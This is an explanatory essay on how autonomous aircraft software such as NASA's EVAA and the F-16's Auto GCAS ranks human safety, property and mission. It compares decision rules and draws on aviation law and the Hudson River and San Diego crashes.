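# Ranking human safety above property and property above mission in autonomous aircraft

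## What it means to rank people, property and mission

An uncrewed cargo aircraft that loses part of its engine power near a town may still have enough to reach its destination across a suburb. Landing on the nearest road or in a lake may do less harm to the people below, but the delivery would fail and the aircraft might be lost. A pilot would weigh the people, the aircraft and the delivery on the spot, but software can do so only if someone has decided beforehand which matters more.

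NASA's Armstrong Flight Research Center in California worked with the US Federal Aviation Administration and the Department of Defense to develop EVAA (Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture), a software system meant mainly for uncrewed aircraft. According to NASA's *Resilient Autonomy Project Develops EVAA Software*, EVAA puts human safety above preventing property damage, and preventing property damage above completing the mission. NASA adds that in some circumstances the software may let the uncrewed aircraft be damaged or destroyed to avoid hitting one with a pilot.

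Ranking people above property and property above mission is a priority ordering, an explicit ranking that determines which objective gives way when two conflict. The best-known one for machines is Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which put human safety first, obedience to orders second and the robot's own survival last. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) calls them the earliest ethical rules for robots.

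### The objectives and their edges

"Human safety" covers both the people aboard, meaning crew and passengers, and third parties, meaning people on the ground or in other aircraft who have no part in the flight. An uncrewed cargo aircraft has nobody aboard, so for EVAA's main use, human safety means the safety of third parties alone. An air taxi would involve both groups, and NASA's one-line ranking leaves open whether a passenger and a passer-by count equally. One can argue that the passer-by deserves more protection because the passenger chose to fly and benefits from the trip, or that all deaths count equally, in which case the software should add the two groups together.

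The ranking needs a measure of harm, because the aircraft can rarely determine whether a landing will hurt anyone. A common measure is expected casualties, the average number of people a flight or manoeuvre would kill or seriously hurt if the aircraft repeated it many times. A 1 in 10,000 chance of killing one person is 0.0001 expected casualties.

Harm to property is hard to separate from harm to people, because cars and buildings may have people inside. *Certifying Emergency Landing for Safe Urban UAV* (2021) rates a busy road as the worst place for a drone to come down in a city, worse than landing on people, because any landing there can cause an accident with several deaths. *Evolutionary Biparty Multiobjective UAV Path Planning* (2026), a study of drone routes over cities, scores the two harms separately. It bases the risk to people on the drone's mass and its speed at impact, and the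 risk to property mainly on how high the drone flies among tall buildings. Separate scores work for planning a route, but in an emergency the software also has to account for whether a building is empty.

Sources differ on where the aircraft itself ranks. NASA's wording has a single level for damage, and Hook and Skoog's slides, *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*, describe EVAA's rules as covering when human life should come before "vehicle safety", which suggests that the aircraft belongs on the middle level with other property. Other work separates them. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) lists damage to the vehicle and damage to property as separate losses, and *Finding a Landing Site on an Urban Area* (2022) describes an emphasis on public safety under which human life and property both matter more than the drone's airframe. A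 decent reason for the separation is that an operator may sacrifice its own aircraft but has no comparable right over a stranger's house.

The mission is the task the operator launched the flight to do, such as a delivery or a survey. It ranks lowest, which seems obvious for a parcel but less so for blood on its way to a hospital. If somebody's life depends on the cargo, failing the mission also harms a person, and classing the delivery only as "mission" will undervalue it. Some concerns, such as the safety of animals, don't fit any of the three levels. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) uses the safety of animals and the safety of property as an example of two rules that a designer may decline to rank against each other.

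### One emergency, four ways to decide

Suppose that the cargo aircraft has three options, with these (invented) consequences:

| Option | Chance of killing one person | Damage | Cargo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: fly on over the suburb | 1 in 10,000 | none | delivered |
| B: land at once on an empty road | none | $50,000 | not delivered |
| C: ditch in a lake | none | $200,000 (the aircraft) | not delivered |

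Under strict priority, no gain on a lower objective can justify any loss on a higher one. Mathematicians call this a lexicographic order because dictionaries sort words by their first letter and use the second only when the first letters match. We can write each option as a list with the most important entry first: expected casualties, damage in dollars, failed deliveries. Flying on becomes (0.0001, 0, 0), the road (0, 50,000, 1) and the lake (0, 200,000, 1). *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) gives the rule for comparing such lists, which is that the first entry that differs decides and later entries are ignored. Flying on loses at the first entry. The road and the lake tie there, but the road does less damage, so strict priority picks B without comparing deliveries.

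*A Homotopy Framework for Constrained Multiobjective Optimization* (2026) describes how a computer can reach the same answer in steps. The computer finds the lowest achievable value of the top objective, keeps only the options that achieve it, then minimises the second objective among those, and so on down the list. If a step has no solution, the procedure stops without an answer, as it would if the aircraft could not reach any landing site.

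The choice of B depends on counting all damage together. Suppose the $50,000 is the price of a stranger's parked truck, and the ranking places other people's property above the operator's own aircraft. The list then has four entries, and strict priority leads to C because the lake does no damage to anyone else's property. The operator loses a $200,000 aircraft to save a $50,000 truck. This result depends on ranking other people's property separately from the aircraft, and NASA's one-line ranking does not specify whether to do so.

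A weighted sum instead multiplies each objective by a number and adds the results into one score, so enough of one objective can outweigh another. At $10 million a life, the expected loss of life from flying on costs 0.0001 × $10 million = $1,000. The road costs $50,000 and the lake $200,000, even with no charge for the missed delivery, so A has the lowest total. On these figures, the aircraft would keep flying over the suburb until the chance of a death reached 1 in 200.

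Over 10,000 emergencies of this kind, an operator that always flew on would kill about one person. An operator that always chose the road would kill nobody, but would pay $500 million for damage and miss 10,000 deliveries. A defender of the weighted sum can argue that $500 million would save far more than one life if spent elsewhere, for instance on better engines. A defender of strict priority can reply that the person under the flight path gets none of the savings and never agreed to bear the risk. Most of the disagreement between the two sides is over this point, which arithmetic cannot settle.

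### Why a very high price on life is still not strict priority

Raising the price of a life in the weighted sum does not give safety strict priority. At $1 billion a life, flying on costs $100,000 and the planner chooses the road. But if the chance of a death falls to 1 in 100,000, flying on costs $10,000 and the aircraft crosses the suburb again. However high the price, the same thing happens when the risk is small enough. *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality* (2026) states the general result for motion planners that no set of weights guarantees the strict-priority answer where costs vary continuously.

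In some problems, weights are enough to enforce a strict ranking. *A column-generation approach for an electricity technician routing and scheduling problem* (2026) ranks completed repair work strictly above travel costs by giving it a single large weight. This works when the top objective changes in steps of a known size and the lower objectives have an upper limit, because the designer can then make one step at the top worth more than everything below it. Counts of repair jobs can change in such steps, but the probability of killing someone does not, since it can be arbitrarily small.

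The same point appears in the theory of rational choice. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences satisfy four axioms acts as if maximising the average of a single score. One axiom, Continuity, says that if a first outcome is better than a second and the second is better than a third, some gamble between the first and third is exactly as good as the second. Suppose the outcomes are a completed delivery, a safe landing without the delivery, and a death. Continuity then implies that some chance of a death is small enough to accept for the sake of the delivery. Strict priority rules this out. Shakerinava and colleagues do so with an axiom called "Safety First", under which any probability of the critically unsafe outcome, however small, makes an option worse than every safe one. They build on Melvin Hausner's 1954 theorem that preferences satisfying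 the other three axioms but not Continuity amount to comparing lists entry by entry.

Taken literally, Safety First would keep every aircraft in its hangar, because every flight adds some risk to people on the ground. One can reply that the ranking applies only once something has gone wrong, but the same problem arises in an emergency. Even the "empty" road in the example carries some risk. In 20 trials, *Drones that Think on their Feet* (2025) had a drone choose its own emergency landing site, and twice it landed on a highway. One of those times no traffic was in sight when the drone decided, but the study still counts the landing as unsafe because traffic could return. If the road in the example has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a fatal collision and the lake has none, strict priority switches from B to C, at an extra cost of $150,000, or $15 billion per life saved. Real risk estimates almost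 never tie exactly, so the lower objectives almost never affect the choice, which often rests on differences smaller than the error in the estimates.

### Limits on risk

A hard constraint is a condition that every permitted action must meet. "No risk to people" rules out flying on and permits both the road and the lake, but does not rank them. To choose between them, designers usually add an objective, such as least damage, which would give B. The more serious weakness is in cases where no option meets the constraint. If the road has traffic and the lake has swimmers, all three options break the rule, and the constraint provides no way to choose among them. Strict priority would still pick the option with the lowest risk.

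The remaining method keeps the ranking but adds a risk threshold, and only risk above the threshold counts against an option on that objective. With a threshold of 1 in 5,000, the 1 in 10,000 risk of flying on doesn't count, so all three options tie on human safety. The comparison then moves to damage, and because flying on causes none, the method picks A. If the threshold is lowered to 1 in 20,000, flying on exceeds it and the choice returns to B. Wongpiromsarn, who formally defines ranked rules of this kind, argues that a threshold keeps the aircraft or car from over-optimising its top rule and lets the lower rules affect the choice.

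A threshold also works better than a hard constraint when every option is bad. If the only options carried risks of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, both would exceed 1 in 5,000, and the method would choose the one that exceeded it by less. The drawback is that risks just below the threshold count as zero. An option with a 1 in 5,001 chance of killing someone ranks level with one that has no chance, and saving a dollar of damage is enough to make the method choose it. Somebody also has to pick the threshold, which in the example determines whether the aircraft crosses the suburb. That person makes much the same judgement as someone who sets a price on a life, though the public may find this form easier to accept.

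### Getting a ranking into an aircraft

Many designs build in at least part of the ranking through run-time assurance, in which simple, trusted software monitors a complex controller and takes over before the aircraft crosses a safety limit. Hobbs and colleagues describe a primary controller that flies the mission and may be a human, an autopilot or a neural network that nobody can fully verify. A monitor checks for one hazard, such as the ground, and when that hazard is near, it signals a switch to transfer control to a backup controller, which flies a recovery manoeuvre such as rolling the wings level and pulling up. The primary controller regains control once the danger has passed, as Mark Skoog, who led the EVAA work, explained in Aviation Week's *Giving Autonomous Aircraft a Moral Compass* (2021). The monitor has to act early because a diving aircraft can be well above the ground and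 already too low and too fast to pull out. Run-time assurance is attractive for certification because engineers have to prove the simple parts correct but can leave the complex controller largely unproved. ASTM's industry standard, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), offers the method as an alternative to assuring the complex software at design time.

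With a single monitor, the ranking is safety over mission, and *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) notes that backup manoeuvres often sacrifice the task for that reason. With several monitors, the switch needs a finer ranking, because the manoeuvre that avoids a hillside may lead towards another aircraft. In EVAA, a central function that NASA calls the Moral Compass chooses between manoeuvres.

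## How pilots and aviation law apply the ranking

On a crewed aircraft, the pilot makes the choice that EVAA leaves to the Moral Compass, and the law gives the pilot a lot of freedom. The main US rules for flying are in Part 91 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations (published online as the eCFR). Under section 91.3 in eCFR's *Title 14*, the pilot in command has final authority over the operation of the aircraft. The section doesn't list what to save first, but it lets the pilot break any rule in Part 91 as far as necessary in an emergency that requires immediate action. For example, a pilot who has lost an engine may fly below a minimum height or turn without permission from air traffic control. The pilot must send the FAA a written report if the agency asks for one.

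The *Rules of the Air* of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets worldwide standards for flying, also give the pilot final authority. These rules, which are Annex 2 to the convention that governs international aviation, allow the pilot to deviate from them only when absolutely necessary for safety.

### What the law ranks and what it only lists

Most of these rules name people and property together without ranking them. Section 91.13 bans careless or reckless flying that would "endanger the life or property of another", and ICAO's rule is nearly identical. Section 91.15, on dropping objects from an aircraft, also covers hazards to "persons or property".

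The words "of another" separate other people's property from the pilot's own. A pilot who wrecks their own aircraft while alone in an empty field has endangered nobody else's life or property. This gives some legal support to ranking the operator's own aircraft below a stranger's truck. The support is weaker for an airline pilot, whose aircraft also belongs to someone else.

The rules on minimum heights come closest to favouring people over property. Under section 91.119, in eCFR's *Minimum safe altitudes*, a pilot must stay high enough to make an emergency landing after an engine failure "without undue hazard to persons or property on the surface". AOPA's *Minimum Safe Altitudes*, a legal briefing from the US pilots' association, explains that this part of the rule sets no fixed height because the safe height depends on the area below. Over a congested part of a town, or over any open-air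 crowd, the pilot must also stay 1,000 feet above the highest obstacle within 2,000 feet. This extra height presumably would not apply over a field full of parked cars. Over open water and thinly populated land, the rule treats people and property alike, and the pilot must keep 500 feet from any person, vessel, vehicle or structure.

"Undue" works like a risk threshold without a number. It allows some hazard to people on the ground, but the pilot, and later perhaps a court, must decide how much. ICAO uses the same word, but Justice Canada's *Minimum Altitudes and Distances* omits it. Over a built-up area or a crowd, a Canadian pilot must be able to land in an emergency "without creating a hazard". As written, that is a hard constraint, and few aircraft could meet it over the middle of a large city. The Canadian rule also sets a fixed minimum of 1,000 feet above obstacles for aeroplanes, which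 is much easier to check.

The law is clearer about where the mission ranks. Section 91.7 requires the pilot to discontinue the flight when a mechanical, electrical or structural fault makes the aircraft unairworthy, with no exception for important trips. ICAO requires pilots to plan before departure what they will do if they cannot complete the flight, and to give way to any aircraft they know must make an emergency landing.

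NASA's ranking therefore goes further than the written rules for crewed flight, which put safety above the mission but do not put people above property. The omission rarely troubles a pilot, since steering away from houses protects both the buildings and the people in them, and investigators can judge an unusual case afterwards. A programmer has to settle the order in advance. (Most small drones come under a separate set of rules, Part 107.)

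### US Airways flight 1549

On 15 January 2009, an Airbus A320 left New York's LaGuardia airport for Charlotte, North Carolina, with 155 people aboard. About two minutes later it hit a flock of birds and lost almost all thrust in both engines, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) summary *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds*. The captain landed on the Hudson River about three and a half minutes after the bird strike. Everyone survived, though five people were seriously injured.

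At the time of the strike, the aircraft was about 4.5 miles from the nearest LaGuardia runway and 9.5 miles from Teterboro, an airport in New Jersey. The captain told investigators that a turn towards LaGuardia would have been "an irrevocable choice, eliminating all other options". The NTSB's full accident report adds that a direct return would have crossed Manhattan and put people on the ground at risk.

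In April 2009, the investigators used simulators in Toulouse, France, to test whether the aircraft could have reached an airport. Pilots made 20 attempts, starting just before the engines failed, and the investigators discarded five because of bad data or simulator faults. They also tried one return after a 35-second delay, to allow for the time a real crew needs to understand the failure and decide what to do.

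| Attempted landing | Runs | Successful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LaGuardia runway 13, immediate turn | 7 | 5 |
| LaGuardia runway 22, immediate turn | 6 | 2 |
| Teterboro runway 19, immediate turn | 2 | 1 |
| LaGuardia runway 13, after 35 seconds | 1 | 0 |

The immediate turns succeeded in 8 of 15 runs, but the investigators had fully briefed the pilots, who knew what would fail and turned without hesitating. On the real flight, the first officer spent 30 to 40 seconds trying to restart engines that could not be restarted from the cockpit. The NTSB concluded that the river offered the best chance of a survivable accident.

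A single delayed run is weak evidence that a real crew could never have made it back. MPR News' *A final look at Flight 1549* (2010) reported that the tests showed the captain could have returned safely. It also cited a filing in which Airbus called a return to runway 13 "technically feasible" but judged that the pilots had decided correctly. Those two judgments can both be true, because pilots who knew what was coming reached runway 13 five times out of seven, but a captain who tried it and fell short could have come down in a city.

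Landing on the river was also risky. The aircraft's certification for water landings assumed that it would touch down at a descent angle of about half a degree. Pilots aimed for that angle in 12 usable simulator runs, but in 11 of them they came in at between 1.5 and 3.6 degrees. The real flight came in at 3.4 degrees and hit the water at more than three times the vertical speed assumed in certification, crushing part of the rear fuselage. The NTSB attributed the good outcome mostly to fortunate circumstances. The water was calm, the visibility was good and the crew was very experienced. The aircraft also carried flotation equipment that the rules did not require for that flight, and the first rescue vessel arrived within four minutes.

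The crew put lives above the aircraft and the trip to Charlotte, as EVAA's ranking would require. But the river was the better option for both the passengers and the people in Manhattan, which made the choice easier. If turning back had offered the passengers a 70% chance of survival and the river 50%, the captain would have had to weigh the 155 people aboard against an unknown number in the streets. Neither Part 91 nor NASA's one-line ranking settles that conflict.

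The flight also shows how a strict order can go wrong. Airbus ranks its audible warnings so that they do not overload the pilot. During the descent, warnings about the approaching ground suppressed the low-speed warning, and the captain flew slower than he intended. The display still showed his speed, but the NTSB thought other demands on the crew's attention might have kept them from watching it. The low speed contributed to the hard impact. Both warnings were meant to protect the same people, so silencing one removed useful information without resolving any conflict between objectives.

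### The F/A-18 crash in San Diego

Five weeks earlier, a Marine Corps pilot whose F/A-18D Hornet was failing also had to choose between an approach over water and one over a city. He was on a training flight from an aircraft carrier off San Diego. The Marine Corps did not release its investigative report (KPBS, 2009), so the public account of the inquiry comes mainly from officers' March 2009 briefing.

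CBS News' *Marines Ignored Warnings In Jet Crash* gives the sequence of events from that briefing. Ten minutes into the flight, one engine showed low oil pressure, and the pilot shut it down seven minutes later. A squadron representative on the carrier told him to land at North Island, a Navy base at the tip of a peninsula, with an approach over water. After 25 minutes, he got a low-fuel warning while still 61 miles from North Island. Air traffic controllers repeatedly offered him a landing there. Officers at Miramar, his squadron's base about 10 miles further north, cleared him to land at their base instead, on a route over housing. The jet still had about 340 gallons of fuel, but the fuel could not reach the second engine. The pilot ejected two miles from Miramar's runway and survived. The jet hit a house and killed a woman, her two infant daughters and her mother.

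The inquiry faulted the Miramar officers for clearing the pilot to land at the inland base when North Island was closer. It faulted the pilot for not consulting the emergency checklist and not grasping how serious his problems were. Colonel John Rupp, who presented the findings, said landing at North Island would have been "the prudent and correct decision", according to AVweb's *Marine Officials Blame Bad Choices In Fatal F/A-18 Crash*. The military relieved four officers of duty and reprimanded nine other people.

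The officers seem to have considered whether the jet could land safely but given too little weight to the people under its path if it could not reach the runway. The evidence that they valued the jet above a family is weak. According to Rupp, they preferred Miramar for its longer runway, which gives a damaged aircraft more room to stop, and believed that the jet was closer to the base than it was. Some residents suspected that the Marines wanted to avoid the trouble of repairing the jet at another base, and KPBS reported that the motives remained unclear after the briefing.

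Strict priority for third parties would have helped here. The officers could have chosen North Island knowing only that one approach crossed water and the other crossed homes. A weighted sum would have required them to estimate the chance of a second engine failure, and they were overconfident about the jet. A risk threshold could have failed in the same way, because an officer who believed that the second engine would keep running might have judged the danger to residents to be below the threshold and chosen the longer runway. Strict priority sometimes sacrifices a great deal to avoid a tiny risk, but it gives people less room to rationalize a dangerous option.

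The interests of the pilot and the people below also diverged, unlike in the Hudson landing. The pilot had an ejection seat, and once he used it nobody was steering the jet. The flight would have counted as a success under an instruction to protect "human safety" that covered only the people aboard.

An earlier decision to keep flying the jet had put the mission ahead of safety. Maintenance crews had found signs of trouble with its fuel transfer in July, and the Marines flew it another 146 times before it crashed. Rupp said that the successful flights had "lured the maintenance personnel into a state of complacency". The flights were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed, because an aircraft with a 1 in 100 chance of crashing on every flight would still get through 146 of them nearly a quarter of the time.

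### Why people come before property

The surviving relatives sued, and their case illustrates the most common reason for the ranking, that money can replace property but cannot make up for a death. In *Yoon et al v United States et al* (2011), the US District Court for the Southern District of California recorded that the two sides had agreed on $65,000 for the family's destroyed belongings, but they could not agree on compensation for the deaths. They differed even on the mother's future earnings, seemingly the easiest loss to calculate. The family's economist estimated about $1.48 million and the government's accountant $0.71 million, although both assumed that she would have worked to 65. The judge accepted that no sum could truly make up for the deaths and awarded $17.8 million, as CBS News' *U.S. to pay $18M for fighter jet crash into home* reported.

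Insurance supports the same order because it can compensate people for a burned house but not for their own deaths. An operator can also insure its own aircraft, which makes the aircraft more reasonable to sacrifice. Insurance works less well for irreplaceable property, such as the contents of a museum, and a ranking that values all property only in dollars will undervalue it.

Consent is a further reason to rank third parties above passengers. The passengers on flight 1549 had chosen to fly, while the family in San Diego was at home. Consent also supports ranking other people's property above the operator's own aircraft. I don't think consent alone supports ranking people above property, which is what its supporters want, because the owner of a parked truck never agreed to take part in the flight either.

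The mission comes last because the operator can usually try again. The airline could put its passengers on another flight to Charlotte, and the Marines could repeat a training exercise.

These reasons make a strong case that people matter more than property, but they don't establish strict priority. If money cannot make up for a death, an operator cannot excuse a dangerous flight by promising to pay afterwards, but that doesn't mean the operator should accept any amount of property damage to remove a one-in-a-billion risk to a person. The law tolerates hazards that are not "undue", which suggests that its drafters didn't believe in strict priority either.

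### When damage or a failed mission costs lives

One objection to the ranking is that damaging property can hurt people who are nowhere near it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the cargo aircraft can either land on a road, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a driver, or hit a power line with nobody nearby. The line supplies 20,000 homes, some with medical equipment, and the blackout gives each home a 1 in 10 million chance of a death. The expected number of deaths is 0.001 for the road and 0.002 for the power line, so hitting the power line is twice as dangerous to people.

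The ranking still works if the software counts those deaths as harm to people, but it is hard to decide which indirect deaths to include. Any large financial loss leaves somebody with less to spend on health and safety, so one could attach a tiny number of expected casualties to every dollar of damage. Property would then have no separate level, and the ranking would become a weighted sum of direct and indirect deaths. A designer can avoid this by counting only direct and foreseeable harm, for example by marking hospitals, power lines and fuel depots on the aircraft's map as dangerous to hit. That seems sensible to me, although the designer has to judge where the cutoff lies because the ranking does not specify it.

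The other objection is that some missions save lives, as a delivery of blood might. If such missions count partly as human safety, an air ambulance pilot should accept worse weather for a dying child than for someone with a broken leg. Many air ambulance operators try to prevent this by withholding the patient's age and condition from the pilot until the pilot has decided whether the flight is safe. Medical staff decide separately whether the patient needs a helicopter.

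FAA rules for helicopter air ambulances, in Part 135 of Title 14, fit this separation. They require operators to have a preflight risk analysis that covers terrain, weather, fuel, crew fatigue and other factors. Operators must also have a way to find out whether another company has already refused the flight. The patient's condition is not among the factors the analysis is required to cover.

A pilot who knows less about the patient may make a worse decision. If a flight has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing the four people aboard, the expected number of deaths is 0.004, and the flight would be worth making for a patient whose chance of survival it raises by 10 percentage points. A pilot who applies the same safety limit to every flight may refuse it. Operators who withhold the details expect sympathy to make the pilot underestimate the risk, so that an estimated 1 in 1,000 is really 1 in 50.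 At 1 in 50, the expected number of deaths is 0.08, which offsets most of the benefit. A crash would also kill the patient, who might have been taken by road instead.

It is hard to tell how many accidents the practice has prevented, because operators combine it with weather limits, risk checklists and night-vision equipment. The case for it is also weaker for an uncrewed aircraft, because no crew is at risk and sympathy can't distort the software's estimates. But someone would still have to enter how urgent the delivery is, and a hospital waiting for blood has a strong incentive to enter the highest value.

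## The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system

A pilot can choose between people, property and mission only while conscious and aware of where the ground is. A hard turn can drain blood from the brain until the pilot passes out, and in cloud or darkness the inner ear can give a false sense of which way is up. Either can cause a pilot to fly an undamaged jet into the ground, which the US Air Force calls controlled flight into terrain. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* attributes 26% of the Air Force's aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such accidents.

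The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of a fighter that is about to hit the ground, pulls it up and returns control to the pilot. Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, developed it with the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) and NASA. It is a run-time assurance system that monitors a single hazard, and NASA later built EVAA on it. But its design requirements seem to reverse EVAA's ranking, because they put the mission above preventing a crash.

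### From prediction to recovery

*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations* (Griffin, Turner and colleagues, 2012) describes how the system works. The software locates the jet on a digital map of terrain heights and repeatedly computes the path the jet would follow if a recovery began at that instant. The recovery is a roll to wings level followed by a pull-up at 5 g (five times normal gravity).

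Next, the software scans the part of the map that the jet could reach. In straight flight, this area is a fan spreading from the nose. In a turn, the fan bends into the turn, and in a steep dive the area becomes an octagon because the jet could leave the dive in any direction. The software divides the area into strips across the flight path and keeps only the highest point in each, leaving a side-on profile of the ground. If the predicted recovery path touches that profile, the software triggers the recovery.

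The software can wait until the last possible moment because it uses the jet's recovery path rather than its current path. If a jet is diving at a hillside, the software does nothing as long as an immediate pull-up would still clear the hill. The height at which it acts therefore depends on the jet's speed and angle. In two recoveries over Nevada in 2020, it took over at about 2,600 feet above the ground in one and 4,000 feet in the other, according to Popular Science's *Two fighter pilots passed out over Nevada last year*.

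According to NASA, the system warns the pilot, then locks the controls if the pilot does nothing. Lockheed Martin mentions a pilot override, however, and both Nevada pilots woke during the pull-up and helped with it, so the lock is not absolute. The pilot regains full control once the jet is clear of the terrain.

A fighter needs only this one manoeuvre because it has enough engine power to climb steeply. The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System* describes open-source versions for other aircraft, with at least three manoeuvres for slower and less powerful types: a straight climb and a climbing turn to each side.

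### Why preventing collisions ranks last

Griffin and colleagues list three top-level requirements "in order of precedence":

1. Do No Harm: the system must not cause an accident.
2. Do Not Interfere: the system must not stop the pilot from carrying out the mission.
3. Prevent Collisions: the system must prevent collisions with the ground.

The system goes inactive if preventing a collision might harm the aircraft or stop the mission. Amy Burns, a programme manager at AFRL, described the same order of priorities to Shapiro in *Point of Recovery*. She said harm includes losing control of the aircraft or manoeuvring beyond what the aircraft or pilot can withstand. She also said the system must let pilots fly low, attack ground targets, dogfight and fly in close formation, so that it doesn't interfere with the mission.

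The developers had already seen the problem of too much interference in earlier F-16s, which carried several systems that only warned the pilot. A warning has to come early enough for the pilot to react. A jet at 600 mph covers 880 feet a second, so allowing two seconds for a reaction means sounding the alarm 1,760 feet sooner. At that distance, a pilot flying low on purpose may be in no danger. Griffin and colleagues report that pilots learned to ignore the warnings, and that pilots who were overloaded, disoriented or unconscious missed them. More training did not prevent the accidents either.

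An automatic recovery needs no reaction time, so it can wait until it is too late for the pilot to avoid the crash. By then, almost any pilot who was awake and knew where the ground was would already have pulled up. Waiting therefore prevents most unwanted recoveries, known as nuisance fly-ups, while still allowing the system to save the jet.

The FAA VAIL Project explains that pilots will switch off a system that keeps interrupting them with nuisance fly-ups, and so lose its protection. A nuisance fly-up can also distract or disorient a pilot who was flying safely. In close formation, an unexpected 5 g pull could presumably send the jet into a neighbouring aircraft.

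Invented numbers can show how much this matters. Suppose that one flight in 100,000 would end in a fatal crash that the system could prevent, and that the system makes a needless recovery on one flight in 1,000. It would then make 100 needless recoveries for every pilot it saved. If one needless recovery in 100 killed the pilot, the system would kill as many pilots as it saved, even if nobody ever switched it off. Now suppose that engineers make it less ready to intervene, so that needless recoveries fall to one flight in 100,000 but it misses a tenth of the real collisions. It would then save 90 pilots for each one it killed.

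Read literally, though, Do No Harm would rule out even the cautious version, which still causes an occasional accident. "Shall not cause an accident" is a hard constraint that no engineer can guarantee meeting. Giving extra weight to the deaths the system causes is defensible, since its victims would have been in no danger without it. But refusing to accept even one such death to save 90 lives would be hard to justify to the other pilots.

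### Does this order conflict with EVAA's?

EVAA ranks outcomes for a whole aircraft, while the Auto GCAS requirements govern when one safety device may act. The two priority orders lead to the same action when a crash is otherwise certain, because pulling the jet up doesn't sacrifice a mission it could still have completed.

Strict priority for human safety can conflict with Auto GCAS's "Do Not Interfere" principle when the danger is uncertain. Suppose faulty position data leaves a 10% chance that the jet will hit a ridge, and pulling up would be safe but would ruin an attack run. Strict priority would require the pull-up, but Auto GCAS would stay inactive if it could not confirm that a collision was imminent. The FAA VAIL Project acknowledges that Do Not Interfere puts the mission above "being as safe as conceivably possible".

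The usual defence of Do Not Interfere is that pilots leave the system on if it rarely intervenes, which saves more lives over the years. On that reasoning, the requirement protects people and does not deeply conflict with EVAA. But it also reflects a military judgement that some missions are worth the danger of flying near the ground, which a strict ranking of human safety above mission would not allow.

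The argument about pilots switching the system off is weaker for an uncrewed cargo aircraft, which has nobody aboard to disorient. Its designers could accept more needless recoveries to prevent more collisions, as long as the recoveries did not endanger other aircraft.

Auto GCAS also doesn't have to choose between people and property, because a pull-up saves both the pilot and the jet. It has no way to rank people on the ground either, because its map records the height of the terrain but not who lives there.

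### Flight tests and nuisance fly-ups

The first version flew on a research F-16 in the mid-1980s and used a radar altimeter, which measured the distance to the ground directly below but could not detect a mountain ahead. Engineers switched to digital terrain maps in 1992. The final test programme ended in autumn 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic fly-ups "without a single failure", according to Shapiro.

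That is a strong result, but it can't rule out rare failures. If each fly-up were an independent trial, 1,670 successes in a row would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 1 in 560, at 95% confidence. The test pilots also set up the dives deliberately, while real emergencies can involve combinations of conditions that nobody thought to test.

Griffin and colleagues, who worked for Lockheed Martin and the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), say the tests showed that the system would have prevented every past F-16 crash of this kind with the landing gear up. According to AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, the system can prevent 98% of deaths in crashes of this kind. Both figures come from the developers and describe what the system should do, so its record in service is better evidence.

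Testers check for nuisance fly-ups by deliberately flying low and confirming that the system doesn't activate. NAVAIR's *Auto-GCAS team integrates life-saving system on F-35, wins Collier trophy* (2019) describes an F-35C, the US Navy's version of the jet, flying through West Virginia as close to the ground as it would in operations to confirm that there were no false warnings. In the Air Force Research Laboratory's *F-35s begin Auto GCAS test flights*, Tucker Hamilton, who directed the F-35 test force, said the first objective was to do no harm and testers also had to make sure the system had no "nuisance issues".

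The official tallies count saves but not needless fly-ups, in which the system interrupts a pilot who is flying safely. Pilots' attitudes offer some indirect evidence of how often these happen. Mark Ruddell, an engineer at the Air Force Safety Center, said that pilots once objected to a computer flying their aircraft but now ask when they will get the system (Cremedas, 2022, *SOFTWARE SAVES LIVES*). Ruddell had lobbied for the system, so he is not neutral, but pilots would be unlikely to ask for it if it had a reputation for constant interruptions.

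Pilots who trust the system to save them may fly less carefully. Hamilton warned pilots not to use Auto GCAS "as a crutch" and to fly as though it weren't there.

### Lives saved since 2014

The Air Force began fitting the system to its F-16s in September 2014, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, although Air Force Reserve Command dates the first installations to 2013. Hook and Skoog say it was introduced across the F-16 fleet in 2014–15. Lockheed Martin announced in July 2019 that the Air Force's F-35As were the first F-35s to receive it, about seven years ahead of the original plan. The US Navy will also install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

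The latest count, from Lockheed Martin, is that the system has saved 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The head of the company's Israeli branch repeated it in December 2026 when she announced that Israel's F-16s would get the system, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). NASA's figure of 11 pilots and AFRL's of 12 appear to be older versions of the same count.

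In an interview with Cremedas, Colonel Matthew Crowell of the Air Force Safety Center gave a higher total of 15 people saved. That total appears to consist of 12 people in F-16s and three in F-22s. Lockheed Martin accepts only one of the F-22 cases, and Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* explains why the counts differ. The F-22's version uses a fixed minimum altitude that the pilot sets, and does not calculate the last moment for a recovery over the terrain below. In one disputed case, an alert sounded at 1,540 feet over the Gulf of Mexico and the pilot pulled up unaided, so counting it as a save requires guessing what the pilot would have done without the alert.

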